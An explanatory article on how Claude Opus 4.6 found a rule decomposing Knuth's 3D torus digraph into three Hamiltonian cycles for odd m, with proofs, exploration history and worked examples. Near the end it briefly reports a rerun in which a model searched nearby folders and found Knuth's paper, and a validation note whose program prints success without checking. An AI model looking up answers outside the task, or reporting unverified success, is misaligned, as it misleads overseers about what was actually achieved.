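# Claude Opus 4.6's construction for Knuth's Hamiltonian cycle problem

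## The problem Knuth posed

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model from Anthropic, found a rule that solves a graph theory problem for every odd size of a certain grid. The problem came from Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who has been writing *The Art of Computer Programming* since 1962, and his friend Filip Stappers gave it to the model. In *Claude's Cycles* (2026), a note dated 28 February and revised in March, Knuth proved that the rule works and described how it was found.

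Knuth's problem uses a three-dimensional grid that wraps round at its edges, with one-way links from each point to three of its neighbours. The task is to divide all the links among three closed routes, each visiting every point exactly once.

### The grid and its arcs

A directed graph, or digraph, is a set of points, called vertices, with one-way links, called arcs, between some of them. Knuth's digraph has m³ vertices, where m is a whole number. Each vertex has three coordinates i, j and k, which run from 0 to m−1. Knuth writes them side by side, so 021 is the vertex with i = 0, j = 2 and k = 1. For m = 3 there are 27 vertices, from 000 to 222, arranged like the small cubes in a 3×3×3 block.

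Three arcs leave every vertex, and each raises one coordinate by 1 modulo m, so m−1 becomes 0. Knuth's word for this is "bump". With m = 3, bumping i takes 021 to 121, bumping j takes it to 001, and bumping k takes it to 022. Three arcs also arrive at every vertex; those into 021 come from 221, 011 and 020. The digraph has 3m³ arcs, or 81 for m = 3.

Because of the wrapping, the grid has no corners or faces, and every vertex has the same surroundings. Mathematicians call this shape a three-dimensional torus. The arcs run only one way, so when m is 3 or more, no arc leads from 121 back to 021, and a route has to bump i m−1 times to lower it by one.

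### Hamiltonian cycles and decompositions

A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed directed route that visits every vertex of a graph exactly once. It is named after the mathematician William Rowan Hamilton, who based a game on such routes around a dodecahedron, but Knuth (2025), in *Hamiltonian Paths and Cycles*, traces closed knight's tours of a chessboard back to the ninth century. Deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle is NP-complete, even for undirected graphs in which only three edges meet at each vertex. This means the problem is as hard as any whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

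Knuth's grid is so regular that one Hamiltonian cycle is easy to write down. For m = 3, one such cycle starts at 000 and bumps k twice, j once, k twice, j once, k twice, and i once. These nine bumps cover the vertices with i = 0 and lead to 120. Repeating them twice covers the vertices with i = 1 and i = 2, and the last bump returns to 000. Similar patterns work for every m.

This cycle uses 27 of the 81 arcs, one out of each vertex and one into each. The other 54 would have to form two more Hamiltonian cycles, using each arc exactly once. A division of all 3m³ arcs into three Hamiltonian cycles, each of length m³, is called a decomposition. The difficulty is that the arcs left by one Hamiltonian cycle may not form two more.

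Google DeepMind's *Claude's Cycles*, which states the problem for the proof checker Lean, uses permutations to make the definition exact. Each route is represented by a map that sends every vertex to the next one on the route. The route is a Hamiltonian cycle when every step follows an arc and the map is a permutation consisting of a single cycle through all the vertices. A decomposition is three such permutations that together use each arc exactly once.

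Knuth asked for "a general decomposition of the arcs into three directed m³-cycles", for all m > 2. He wanted a construction stated in terms of m, whereas a list of 81 labelled arcs settles only m = 3.

### Where the question came from, and how old it is

Knuth came across the problem while drafting a part of *The Art of Computer Programming* on Hamiltonian cycles in digraphs. He circulates drafts online and asks readers for help. His draft of 4 December 2025 has a preface that lists open questions, some of them in the answers to exercises, and an unfinished section on directed graphs. One exercise, similar to the grid problem, asks for three Hamiltonian cycles that together contain every edge of an undirected graph with 64 vertices. Knuth had solved the grid problem for m = 3 and asked for a generalization in the answer to an exercise.

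Knuth had been working on the problem for "several weeks" when the solution arrived. Some reports wrongly made it much older, including a blog post of 5 March titled *Claude Opus 4.6 Solved a 30-Year Problem* (2026). Rosendahl (2026), in *From the president*, a column in the journal of the TeX Users Group, describes a conjecture that Knuth had formulated recently. Faisal (2026), in *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks*, a report on a lecture that Knuth gave on 3 December 2026, dates the start of the story to February. The book series and the research on neighbouring questions do go back decades, which probably caused the confusion.

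### What was known by February 2026

Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider proved in 1982 that no decomposition exists for m = 2. Counting arcs shows what a decomposition would require. The eight vertices are the corners of a cube, and each edge carries two arcs, one in each direction. A Hamiltonian cycle has eight arcs. It must bump each coordinate an even number of times to return to its start, and at least twice to reach both sides of the cube, so it bumps one coordinate four times and the other two twice each. The digraph has eight arcs for each coordinate, so one cycle would need four i-bumps, another four j-bumps and the third four k-bumps.

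The cube has four edges in the i direction, and the cycle with four i-bumps uses all of them. The cycle with four j-bumps has to go in the order j, i, j, k, j, i, j, k, since any other order doubles back or closes early. It therefore bumps j twice between its two i-bumps, so both i-bumps happen at the same value of j. For the same reason, the third cycle makes both of its i-bumps at one value of k. Exactly one i-edge has both of these values, so all three cycles would have to use it. That edge carries only two arcs, so the decomposition is impossible.

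Knuth solved the case m = 3 himself. Stappers then found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, where the largest grid has 4,096 vertices and 12,288 arcs. These results made it very likely that decompositions exist for every m above 2, odd or even, but they did not provide a formula.

Mathematicians had long studied closely related problems about Cartesian products of directed cycles. A directed cycle of length m is a ring of m vertices with arcs all pointing the same way around. The product of two such rings is a flat grid that wraps around in both directions, where each arc moves one step along one ring and keeps the position on the other unchanged. Knuth's digraph is the product of three rings of equal length.

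*Arc-disjoint hamiltonian paths in Cartesian products of directed cycles* (Darijani, Miraftab and Morris, 2022) collects the older theorems. Trotter and Erdős showed that the product of two rings of lengths m and n has a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when the greatest common divisor of m and n is the sum of two positive whole numbers a and b, where a has no factor in common with m and b has none in common with n. A 2×3 grid has no Hamiltonian cycle, for example, because the greatest common divisor is 1 and no two positive whole numbers add up to 1. Keating showed that the product splits into two Hamiltonian cycles exactly when a and b can be chosen so that neither has a factor in common with m or with n. If the rings are equally long, a = 1 and b = m−1 meet this condition. The m×m grid therefore splits for every m from 2 upwards, including m = 2, which is impossible in three dimensions.

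Curran and Witte proved that the product of three or more directed cycles, of any lengths, has at least one Hamiltonian cycle. Their theorem does not determine how many Hamiltonian cycles the product can contain if no two share an arc. Knuth's question was new because the arcs are one-way. The undirected version, in which a route may follow a link either way, was already solved. Kotzig split the product of two undirected cycles into Hamiltonian cycles in 1973, and later work extended this to any number of cycles of length 3 or more. An undirected version of Knuth's grid therefore splits into three Hamiltonian cycles for every m ≥ 3.

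Darijani and colleagues came closest to Knuth's problem in a journal paper published in 2025. They answered a question Joseph Gallian had asked in 1985 by proving that the product of two directed cycles, or rings, always contains two Hamiltonian paths with no arc in common. A Hamiltonian path visits every vertex once but need not return to its start. They proved the same for four or more rings. Some cases with three rings stayed open until May 2026, when Park (2026) settled them in *Two Arc-Disjoint Hamiltonian Paths in Finite Two-Generated Abelian Cayley Digraphs*. Rings of equal length were not among the open cases, because the 2025 theorem already covered any product in which two of the rings have a product with a Hamiltonian cycle. But finding two paths is a much weaker requirement than finding three cycles. In Knuth's grid, the two paths leave m³ + 2 arcs unused, and the theorem puts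 no condition on those arcs. Knuth had missed the paper when he posed the problem, but it would not have given him the answer.

### Why trying every assignment fails

A decomposition specifies which of the three cycles, numbered 0, 1 and 2, bumps which coordinate at each vertex. Each cycle has to leave the vertex by a different arc, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to choose. A three-digit direction string can record the choice, with 0 for i, 1 for j and 2 for k. For example, "210" means that cycle 0 bumps k, cycle 1 bumps j and cycle 2 bumps i.

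With six choices at each of m³ vertices, there are 6 to the power m³ assignments. For m = 3 that is 6²⁷, or about 10²¹, and a computer checking a billion every second would need about 32,000 years. For m = 5 the number has 98 digits.

Each cycle must enter every vertex exactly once, and most of these assignments fail this test. The direction strings guarantee only that each cycle leaves every vertex once. A search can discard a partial assignment as soon as two arcs of the same cycle lead to the same vertex. An assignment that passes the test gives three sets of closed loops, with every vertex on exactly one loop of each set, but a set may contain several loops instead of a single Hamiltonian cycle. For example, the simplest assignment puts "012" at every vertex, so that cycle 0 always bumps i, cycle 1 always bumps j and cycle 2 always bumps k. It passes the test, but for m = 3, cycle 2 runs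 from 000 to 001 to 002 and back to 000. For any m, each of the three "cycles" consists of m² separate loops of length m.

This second requirement, one loop instead of many, makes the problem awkward to solve by search. *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper* (2026), a blog post of 8 March, calls the check "inherently global". Whether a route closes too early depends on the choices at all the vertices it passes through, and changing a few of them can join two long loops or split one in two. A fault in a partial assignment may not show until the last arcs are added.

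Better search methods greatly reduce the work, as the solutions up to m = 16 show, but they still settle only one value of m at a time. A general answer required a pattern simple enough to state for all m and regular enough for a proof that its loops never close early.

### Layers and the return map

Such a proof becomes much easier if the vertices are grouped by the sum of their coordinates modulo m. The vertices with sum s form layer s. There are m layers of m² vertices each, since i and j can be chosen freely and s then determines k. Every arc raises one coordinate by 1, so it leads from layer s to layer s+1, or from layer m−1 back to layer 0, whatever the direction strings are.

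The Hamiltonian cycle described earlier for m = 3 shows the effect. The table below lists its 27 vertices in order, row by row, and the last vertex leads back to the first.

| Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 001 | 002 |
| 012 | 010 | 011 |
| 021 | 022 | 020 |
| 120 | 121 | 122 |
| 102 | 100 | 101 |
| 111 | 112 | 110 |
| 210 | 211 | 212 |
| 222 | 220 | 221 |
| 201 | 202 | 200 |

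The route returns to layer 0 after every third step. In the first column, 000 leads to 012, 012 leads to 021, and so on until 201 leads back to 000. This mapping is the cycle's return map, which takes each vertex of layer 0 to the vertex of layer 0 that the cycle reaches m steps later.

Park (2026) states the principle as a lemma in *Hamilton decompositions of the directed 3-torus*. If the arcs of one cycle enter and leave every vertex once, they form closed loops. Each loop meets layer 0 once every m steps, so its length is m times the number of layer-0 vertices on it. A loop therefore has length m³ exactly when it contains all m² vertices of layer 0. So the cycle is Hamiltonian exactly when its return map runs through all of layer 0 in a single loop. With "012" at every vertex, the return map sends each vertex of layer 0 to itself, so each loop contains only one vertex of layer 0.

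The reduction shrinks the problem from m³ vertices to m², which for m = 101 means from 1,030,301 to 10,201. It also removes the steady increase in s, which is the same in every cycle and does not affect whether the cycle closes early. The resulting return map often behaves like an odometer. In Park's standard example, it acts on pairs (u, v), both modulo m. It raises u by 1 every time, and it raises v by 1 only when u is 0. After m applications, u is back where it was and v has gone up by 1, so the pair takes every possible value before it first repeats, after m² applications. The first column of the table follows much the same pattern, with i changing at every third return and j going up by 1 at the others.

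The choices in different layers still interact. The return map is a composition of m maps, from layer 0 to layer 1 and onwards. Even if each of these maps is one-to-one, the return map can split into several cycles. But if the direction strings follow a simple rule, a person can work out the return map by hand. Knuth's proof starts from the fact that a cycle returns to the same s every m steps, so it is enough to show that the cycle visits all m² vertices of one layer.

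## How Claude searched: 31 explorations in about an hour

Filip Stappers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the problem in late February 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic released the model. He used Knuth's exact wording and added an instruction that after each run of a test program, Claude had to write the result in a file called plan.md before doing anything else. The 31st of these attempts, which are labelled "explorations" in the log, produced a rule for odd m about an hour after the session began.

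Stappers does not seem to have published the log or an account of his own. The story comes from Knuth, who quotes parts of the log and some of Stappers's messages and describes 15 of the 31 explorations by number.

### Formulas and brute force

Claude began by restating the problem as finding a function, which it called sigma, that assigns a permutation of 0, 1 and 2 to every vertex. These permutations are the direction strings from the previous section.

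Next, Claude looked for a formula using only the strings "012", "120" and "201", which are cyclic shifts of one another. A number g, equal to 0, 1 or 2 at each vertex, then determines the string, so cycle c bumps coordinate c + g, modulo 3. Claude tried linear formulas, where g = p·i + q·j + r·k modulo 3 for constants p, q and r, and some quadratic ones, but none worked.

For m = 3, a short calculation shows why every linear formula fails. The three arcs into a vertex must belong to three different cycles, which happens only if p, q + 1 and r + 2 are all different modulo 3. Of the 27 possible formulas, 6 pass this test. Three of them (g = 0, g = s and g = 2s) depend only on the layer, and such rules always fail, for a reason given below. The others are j + 2k, i + 2j and 2i + k, and each leaves out one coordinate. At 000, where g = 0, one of the cycles bumps the missing coordinate. g stays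 unchanged, so the cycle keeps bumping that coordinate and returns to 000 after three steps.

Exploration 2 was a depth-first search for m = 3, which assigns a string to one vertex at a time and backs up whenever a choice breaks the rules. There are 6²⁷ possible assignments, so Claude found the search too slow without good pruning, a way to recognise early which partial assignments can't succeed.

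### The serpentine pattern

In exploration 3 Claude tried the two-dimensional grid, where each vertex has only the coordinates i and j. It found a route that bumps i a total of m−1 times, then bumps j once, and repeats this m times. For m = 3 the route is 00, 10, 20, 21, 01, 11, 12, 22, 02 and back to 00. Claude called this a serpentine pattern.

The route bumps j only at vertices where i + j is m−1 modulo m. The unused arcs therefore bump i at those vertices and j everywhere else. This is the same pattern with i and j exchanged, so the unused arcs also form a Hamiltonian cycle, and the two cycles split the flat grid's arcs for every m.

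This step impressed Knuth. Claude had recognised the grid as a Cayley digraph, a digraph whose vertices form a group and whose arcs each add one of a few fixed elements, called generators. It had also written the pattern for general m, although only m = 3 appeared in the log.

Exploration 4 extended the pattern to three dimensions. The route still makes m−1 bumps of i between other moves, but those other moves are now m−1 bumps of j followed by one bump of k. Repeating this m²-step pattern m times makes a Hamiltonian cycle, the same one as in the previous section's table but with i and k exchanged. Knuth identified it as the classical modular m-ary Gray code, which lists all base-m numbers of a given length by raising one digit by 1 modulo m at each step. The formula in the log contains a slip and, as written, would give 15 moves for m = 3 instead of 27.

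Claude then removed this cycle from the grid, which left every vertex with two outgoing arcs and two incoming arcs. It noted that the remainder's rigid structure made it hard to decompose. In exploration 5, Claude found some cycles in the remainder, but they did not lead to a solution.

No search of that remainder could have succeeded for any m, because the three-dimensional serpentine is a Hamiltonian cycle that belongs to no decomposition. It bumps i in every layer except layer m−1, so the only unused i-arcs are the m² that leave layer m−1. Suppose cycle 1 takes one of these arcs to a vertex w. Cycle 2 must then take the only other unused arc into w. At the vertex where that arc starts, cycle 1 must take the remaining arc, which is again an i-arc. Repeating this argument covers every vertex of layer m−1, so cycle 1 takes all the unused i-arcs. Cycle 2 therefore never bumps i and cannot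 reach every vertex.

### Layers, and why the layer alone is not enough

Claude tried several other approaches over the next explorations, including one that focused on the choices at the vertices of layer m−1. The first promising idea came in exploration 15, when Claude thought of the division into layers, which it called fibers. It described each vertex by i, j and s instead of i, j and k. A step to the next layer then raises i by 1, raises j by 1, or (for a k-bump) leaves both unchanged. Claude then had to choose, for every i, j and s, which cycle makes which of these three moves.

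The simplest way to use the layers is to give every vertex in a layer the same string, so that the string depends only on s. Claude tried a rule that shifts the string cyclically from one layer to the next, but it failed.

Every rule of this kind has to fail. Suppose a cycle bumps i a times and j b times as it goes from layer 0 through all the other layers and back. Because the strings depend only on s, a and b are the same for every starting vertex in layer 0, so each return adds a to i and b to j. After m returns, the cycle has added ma and mb, which are both 0 modulo m, and is back at its starting point. It visits at most m of the m² vertices in layer 0, so its length is at most m² instead of m³.

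Under Claude's cyclic rule with m = 3, cycle 0 splits the 27 vertices into three loops of nine. It bumps i in layer 0, j in layer 1 and k in layer 2, so the loop from 000 runs through 100, 110, 111, 211, 221, 222, 022, 002 and back to 000.

A criterion from Park shows that a little variation can be enough to avoid this. It applies to a return map that adds a fixed number d to k and an amount α(k) to i, where d shares no factor with m. The map is a single loop if the sum of α(0), ..., α(m−1) also shares no factor with m, and otherwise it splits into several. If all the amounts are equal, their sum is a multiple of m and the map splits into m loops. Raising one amount by 1 joins them into a single loop. In a decomposition, however, changing one cycle this way also changes at least one of the others.

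Random local search in exploration 15 found solutions for m = 3, but Claude saw no general pattern in them. Exploration 18 turned the layer description into a program and searched exhaustively with backtracking, the same basic method that had been too slow in exploration 2. This time it found a decomposition for m = 3 in 0.1 seconds, after examining 10,932 partial assignments. In this solution, all nine vertices of layer 0 had the same string. This is consistent with the argument above, which rules out only solutions where every layer is uniform.

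### Simulated annealing

In exploration 20, Claude used simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate solution and keeps those that improve it. It also accepts some changes that make the candidate worse, which helps it escape dead ends, but it does this less often as the search goes on. For m = 4, this produced a decomposition that again had a uniform layer.

In exploration 21, Claude returned to the two-dimensional serpentine as a way of moving between layers: bump j if i + j is m−1 modulo m, and otherwise bump i. According to the log, a uniform layer 0 with a version of the serpentine in all other layers looked promising if and only if m was odd.

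The serpentine makes it easy to build one Hamiltonian cycle. Suppose a cycle bumps k everywhere in layer 0 and takes a serpentine step in each of the other m−1 layers. The k-bump changes neither i nor j, so the return map amounts to m−1 steps along the serpentine, a loop of length m². Since m−1 and m² have no common factor, the return map runs through all m² vertices, and the cycle is Hamiltonian for every m. Fitting two more cycles around it is harder. If the second cycle follows the mirror-image serpentine, only k-bumps remain for the third in those m−1 layers. If layer 0 is uniform, the third cycle's return map is then the same shift everywhere, so the cycle closes before visiting every vertex.

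Claude then ran large-scale simulated annealing (SA) experiments. These found solutions for individual grids, including m = 4, 6 and 8 in exploration 24, but no general rule. After exploration 25, Claude concluded in its log, "SA can find solutions but cannot give a general construction. Need pure math." An annealed solution for m = 8 is a list of 512 strings, and the method does not favour lists with a pattern that carries over to other values of m.

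### A near miss

Claude now considered dropping the layers and thinking "directly about what makes a Hamiltonian cycle". In exploration 27 it used the three-dimensional serpentine as cycle 0 and made the other two cycles by rotating the coordinates once, replacing i, j and k with j, k and i, and then again. Claude tested all three for m from 3 to 9 and found each one Hamiltonian. They are Hamiltonian for every m, because renaming the coordinates of a Hamiltonian cycle gives another Hamiltonian cycle.

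The question was whether the three cycles ever used the same arc. Outside layer m−1 they never do, because cycle 0 always bumps i, cycle 1 always bumps j and cycle 2 always bumps k. In layer m−1 they follow these rules:

| Cycle | Usual bump in layer m−1 | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | j | k if i = 0 |
| 1 | k | i if j = 0 |
| 2 | i | j if k = 0 |

If none of the three coordinates is 0, the cycles bump j, k and i without conflict. If any coordinate is 0, two cycles take the same arc. Each of the conditions i = 0, j = 0 and k = 0 holds at m vertices of the layer, and three vertices meet two of them, so 3m − 3 = 3(m−1) vertices have conflicts. For m = 9, that is 24 vertices out of 729.

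Claude could not remove the last few conflicts, although the construction looked almost finished. In exploration 29 it proved that many plausible repairs were impossible, and it gave up the approach of changing one layer and obtaining the other cycles by rotation. It concluded that the rule for choosing directions had to be able to give different results at vertices that a rotation maps to one another.

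A short argument rules out every repair confined to layer m−1, with or without rotation. Suppose all the other vertices keep "012". If cycle 0 bumps i at some vertex of layer m−1, it also bumps i in the other m−1 layers and returns to its starting vertex after only m steps. So cycle 0 must never bump i in layer m−1. For the same reason, cycle 1 must never bump j there, and cycle 2 must never bump k. Only the strings "120" and "201" satisfy all three conditions.

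If a vertex of layer m−1 has "120", cycle 0 bumps j there. Cycle 0 would enter the same destination twice if it bumped k at the vertex with j one higher and k one lower, so that vertex must have "120" as well. The same reasoning for cycle 1 shows that the vertex with k one higher and i one lower also has "120". Repeating these two steps reaches every vertex of the layer, so the whole layer has the same string. The strings then depend on s alone, which cannot work. Park's construction for odd m succeeds by changing the strings in two layers and leaving "012" everywhere else.

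### One coordinate per layer

In exploration 30, Claude went back to a solution that simulated annealing had found in exploration 20. It noticed that the string at each vertex depended only on the layer and one coordinate, which was j in layer 0 and i in layers 1 and 2. Only these three layers appear in the log extract, so the solution was probably for m = 3.

For m = 3, a rule of this form consists of nine strings, one for each value of the relevant coordinate in each layer, instead of the 27 in an arbitrary assignment. This reduces the number of possibilities from about 10²¹ to 6⁹, or about ten million. More importantly, a person or a program can try to extend a rule such as "depends on j in layer 0" to larger grids, which is impossible with an unstructured list.

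Each cycle must enter every vertex once, which helps explain why such a pattern appears. Suppose that in some layer one cycle always bumps i, while the other two divide the j-bumps and k-bumps between them. If one of these two bumps j at a vertex, it must also bump j at the vertex with j one higher and k one lower, because a k-bump from there would enter the same vertex as the first j-bump. Repeating this step reaches every vertex of the layer with the same i, so the choice can change only when i changes. Layers where one cycle always bumps j, or always bumps k, behave the same way.

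In exploration 31, Claude turned the observation into a Python program for general m, which gave valid decompositions for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The verdict after exploration 25 was only partly right. Annealing did not produce a general construction by itself, but one of its solutions contained the pattern Claude needed, which Claude had overlooked for ten explorations.

### What Stappers contributed

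Stappers told Knuth that the session did not run smoothly. Claude sometimes stopped on random errors, and when Stappers restarted it, some earlier search results were lost. After every two or three test programs, he also had to remind Claude to keep the log up to date.

Knuth describes Stappers's role as "guidance/coaching", but the interventions he reports were all meant to keep the work going and get it written down, and none was a mathematical hint. When Stappers did suggest a particular tool, in a later session on even m, Knuth recorded it in his note. So Claude probably chose its own changes of direction in the first session, including the move to layers and the return to the old annealing solution, though only a full transcript could settle this.

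Readers of Knuth's note disagreed about how much credit the supervision deserved. *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper* argues that 31 explorations with manual supervision do not count as autonomous research, and describes Claude as a fast, creative collaborator that needs hand-holding. It also says Stappers gave Claude his own solutions up to m = 16, but according to Knuth, Stappers posed the question in the original wording, which contains no solutions. On Hacker News, one commenter credited "careful human guidance". Another replied that Stappers was more like a manager who occasionally checked that work was continuing, which is closer to Knuth's account.

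Still, the reminders may have affected the mathematics. A language model that restarts without notes has no record of what it tried before, and the decisive step in exploration 30 relied on a result from exploration 20. Without the log, that result might have been lost.

*Agentic Neurosymbolic Collaboration for Mathematical Discovery* describes another project from March 2026, in which a human researcher directed the work more closely. The project tackled a problem in combinatorial design and took about fifteen sessions over five days. The researcher set the strategic goals, decided when to change direction, and moved the project to a more promising question after a dead end. Stappers chose the problem and judged the result, but Knuth does not mention him making such decisions in between.

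It is also unclear how reliably Claude Opus 4.6 could have repeated its success. A Hacker News user, lhl, reran the problem with several models, using a simple instruction file that made them keep logs and record failed approaches. In one early attempt, the model got stuck, searched nearby folders and found a copy of Knuth's paper, so lhl ran the models again without access to it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex then found other solutions for odd m, while Opus 4.6 tried more approaches and did not succeed. These informal tests by one person included too few runs to rank the models, but they suggest that luck played some part in Stappers's session. They also suggest that better instructions could have replaced most of his reminders, since all the models kept their logs in the runs without the paper.

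After Claude had solved the odd case, Stappers asked it to continue with even m. It got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its own test programs correctly, so he ended the session. So in February 2026, Opus 4.6 could direct its own search on a research problem for about an hour, but it still needed someone to restart it, protect its notes and notice when it had stopped making progress.

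## The rule and its first tests

The Python program from exploration 31 assigns a direction string to every vertex. Knuth simplified the program and rewrote it in C. To find the string at vertex ijk, first work out its layer s, which is i + j + k modulo m. Then compare one coordinate with 0 or m−1:

| Layer | Condition | String | Cycle 0 bumps | Cycle 1 bumps | Cycle 2 bumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
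| s = 0 | j = m−1 | "012" | i | j | k |
| s = 0 | any other j | "210" | k | j | i |
| 0 < s < m−1 | i = m−1 | "201" | k | i | j |
| 0 < s < m−1 | any other i | "102" | j | i | k |
| s = m−1 | i = 0 | "210" | k | j | i |
| s = m−1 | any other i | "120" | j | k | i |

The digits of a string give the coordinates that cycles 0, 1 and 2 bump, in that order, so "201" means that cycle 0 bumps k, cycle 1 bumps i and cycle 2 bumps j.

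The string depends on j in layer 0 and on i in every other layer, which is the pattern that Claude noticed in exploration 30. k matters only because it helps determine s. The middle layers, those between 0 and m−1, all share the same two strings, so the rule doesn't get longer as m grows.

The rule uses five of the six possible strings, all but "021". The string "102" fills most of every middle layer, so its share of the vertices grows with m. It occurs at m(m−1)(m−2) vertices, which is 6 of 27 for m = 3, 60 of 125 for m = 5 and 97% for m = 101. On a large grid, cycle 0 therefore mostly bumps j, cycle 1 mostly bumps i and cycle 2 mostly bumps k. The other four strings keep the cycles from closing before they have visited every vertex.

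As a function in C, the rule looks like this:

```c
const char *direction(int i, int j, int k, int m) {
    int s = (i + j + k) % m;
    if (s == 0)
        return j == m-1 ? "012" : "210";
    if (s == m-1)
        return i == 0 ? "210" : "120";
    return i == m-1 ? "201" : "102";
}
```

Knuth's program has the same tests inside a loop. It starts each cycle at 000. At each step it prints the current vertex, reads the digit for that cycle and bumps the matching coordinate, and it stops after m³ steps. It prints coordinates in hexadecimal, so each vertex takes three characters when m is at most 16.

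### The instructions for each cycle

Each of the last three columns of the table contains the full instructions for one cycle:

- **Cycle 0.** In layer 0, bump i if j = m−1, and k if not. In the middle layers, bump k if i = m−1, and j if not. In layer m−1, bump k if i = 0, and j if not.
- **Cycle 1.** In layer 0, bump j. In the middle layers, bump i. In layer m−1, bump j if i = 0, and k if not.
- **Cycle 2.** In layer 0, bump k if j = m−1, and i if not. In the middle layers, bump j if i = m−1, and k if not. In layer m−1, bump i.

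Cycle 1 has the shortest instructions, with a single condition in a single layer. Earlier versions of Knuth's note give the range of middle layers for this cycle as 0 < s < m+1, which wrongly includes layer m−1. Knuth corrected this on 16 March, so any comparison with the note should use the latest version.

Cycle 0 bumps i only at the m vertices of layer 0 where j = m−1. For m = 101, that is 101 times in more than a million steps. The route keeps i fixed between bumps, and Knuth's proof for this cycle relies on that.

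### Why every arc belongs to exactly one cycle

Each string contains the digits 0, 1 and 2 once each, so the three cycles leave every vertex by different arcs. Only three arcs leave each vertex, and every arc starts at exactly one vertex, so together the cycles use each of the 3m³ arcs exactly once, whether m is odd or even.

The pattern from exploration 30 also ensures that each cycle enters every vertex exactly once. In layer 0, cycle 1 always bumps j, and the value of j determines which of cycles 0 and 2 bumps i and which bumps k. If an i-bump and a k-bump lead to the same vertex, they start at vertices with the same j, so they belong to different cycles.

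The other layers work the same way, with i in place of j. Cycle 1 always bumps i in the middle layers, cycle 2 always bumps i in layer m−1, and in each case the other two cycles split the j-bumps and k-bumps according to i. So for every m, each cycle consists of closed loops that together cover the whole grid. Park calls any choice of a permutation at each vertex a "direction assignment" and reserves "coloring" for one in which each cycle also enters every vertex once.

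A coloring can still leave a cycle in several pieces. When m = 4, Claude's rule takes cycle 0 from 000 through 001, 011, 021, 022, 023, 033 and 003, then back to 000. Every arc belongs to exactly one cycle, and cycle 0 enters every vertex once, but this loop contains only 8 of the 64 vertices, so cycle 0 is not Hamiltonian.

For any rule of this kind, most of the proof goes into showing that there is only one loop. Maximilian Reitbauer later found a simpler rule that depends only on s and j, and described it in *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*. He shows in one sentence that his three cycles divide up the arcs, but takes several pages to show that each is a single loop.

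### The rule at work for m = 3

The smallest case has one layer of each kind, with nine vertices in each. In layer 0, the three vertices with j = 2 have "012" and the other six have "210". In layer 1, the only middle layer, the three vertices with i = 2 have "201" and the other six have "102". In layer 2, the three vertices with i = 0 have "210" and the other six have "120". Across all 27 vertices, "210" occurs nine times, "102" and "120" six times each, and "012" and "201" three times each.

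Six moves of cycle 0, starting at vertex 100, cover all five strings. Strings are in quotation marks here because some, such as "120", look like vertices.

| Vertex | Layer | Test | String | Cycle 0 bumps | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | i is not 2 | "102" | j | 110 |
| 110 | 2 | i is not 0 | "120" | j | 120 |
| 120 | 0 | j is 2 | "012" | i | 220 |
| 220 | 1 | i is 2 | "201" | k | 221 |
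| 221 | 2 | i is not 0 | "120" | j | 201 |
| 201 | 0 | j is not 2 | "210" | k | 202 |

The other two cycles visit the same vertices in different orders, and each leaves a given vertex by a different arc. At 120, for example, cycle 0 bumps i and goes to 220, cycle 1 bumps j and goes to 100, and cycle 2 bumps k and goes to 121.

The arcs into a vertex also belong to different cycles. For example, the arcs into 000 come from 002, 020 and 200, all in layer 2. At 002 and 020, i = 0, so the string is "210". Cycle 0 therefore takes the k-bump from 002, and cycle 1 takes the j-bump from 020. At 200 the string is "120", so cycle 2 takes the i-bump.

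The complete route of cycle 0 is below. It begins at 022, as in Knuth's listing, because i has just changed to 0 there. Each row continues from the one above.

| Value of i | Vertices in order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 022, 002, 000, 001, 011, 012, 010, 020, 021 |
| 1 | 121, 101, 111, 112, 122, 102, 100, 110, 120 |
| 2 | 220, 221, 201, 202, 200, 210, 211, 212, 222 |

Vertex 222 is in layer 0 and has j = 2, so the cycle bumps i and returns to 022. In each row, j and k take all nine combinations exactly once. The route therefore visits all 27 vertices before it closes, so cycle 0 is Hamiltonian for m = 3.

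Counting the bumps in each cycle shows how differently the three behave:

| | i-bumps | j-bumps | k-bumps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 0 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 27 |
| Cycle 1 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 27 |
| Cycle 2 | 15 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Total | 27 | 27 | 27 | 81 |

Each column totals 27, as it should, because the grid has 27 arcs for each coordinate. The rows also show that renaming the coordinates cannot turn one cycle into another. For example, cycle 0 has two coordinates with 12 bumps each, and neither of the other cycles has two equal counts. In exploration 27 Claude had tried to make all three cycles by rotating a single one, but this rule has none of that symmetry.

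### A stretch of the route for m = 5

With m = 5 there are three middle layers instead of one, so the route makes longer runs of the same bump. One stretch of cycle 0 goes

041 → 141 → 101 → 111 → 121 → 131 → 132.

Vertex 041 is in layer 0 and has j = 4, so the cycle bumps i. The next three vertices, 141, 101 and 111, are in layers 1, 2 and 3. Since i is not 4, the cycle bumps j at each of them. Vertex 121 is in layer 4, and since i is not 0, the cycle bumps j again. The cycle then returns to layer 0 at 131, where j is 3, so it bumps k.

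The behaviour changes once i reaches 4. The route then includes

343 → 443 → 444 → 440 → 441 → 401.

The first step is again an i-bump from layer 0. In the middle layers, at 443, 444 and 440, the cycle now bumps k instead of j because i = m−1. At 441, in layer 4, it bumps j. This switch is one reason Knuth's proof has to treat different values of i separately.

### The tests up to m = 101

A program that tests the rule for one value of m has to follow each cycle from some starting vertex and check that it visits all m³ vertices before repeating any. It is not enough to check that the route is back at its start after m³ steps. For m = 4, the loop of 8 vertices repeats exactly eight times in 64 steps, so Knuth's program would still print 000 as the last vertex of cycle 0.

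*Validation and Mechanism Analysis for Claude’s Cycles* (2026), a note produced with the small language model Qwen3.5-9B, contains a similar mistake. It reports that all three cycles passed for m = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, but its program performs no checks. After m³ steps, the program prints a return to 000 and the words "Full Hamiltonian Cycle", regardless of where the route ended. The note's listings of cycle 0 for m = 3 and m = 5 do agree with Knuth's.

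Claude's own tests in exploration 31 had covered the same five values, up to a grid of 1,331 vertices.

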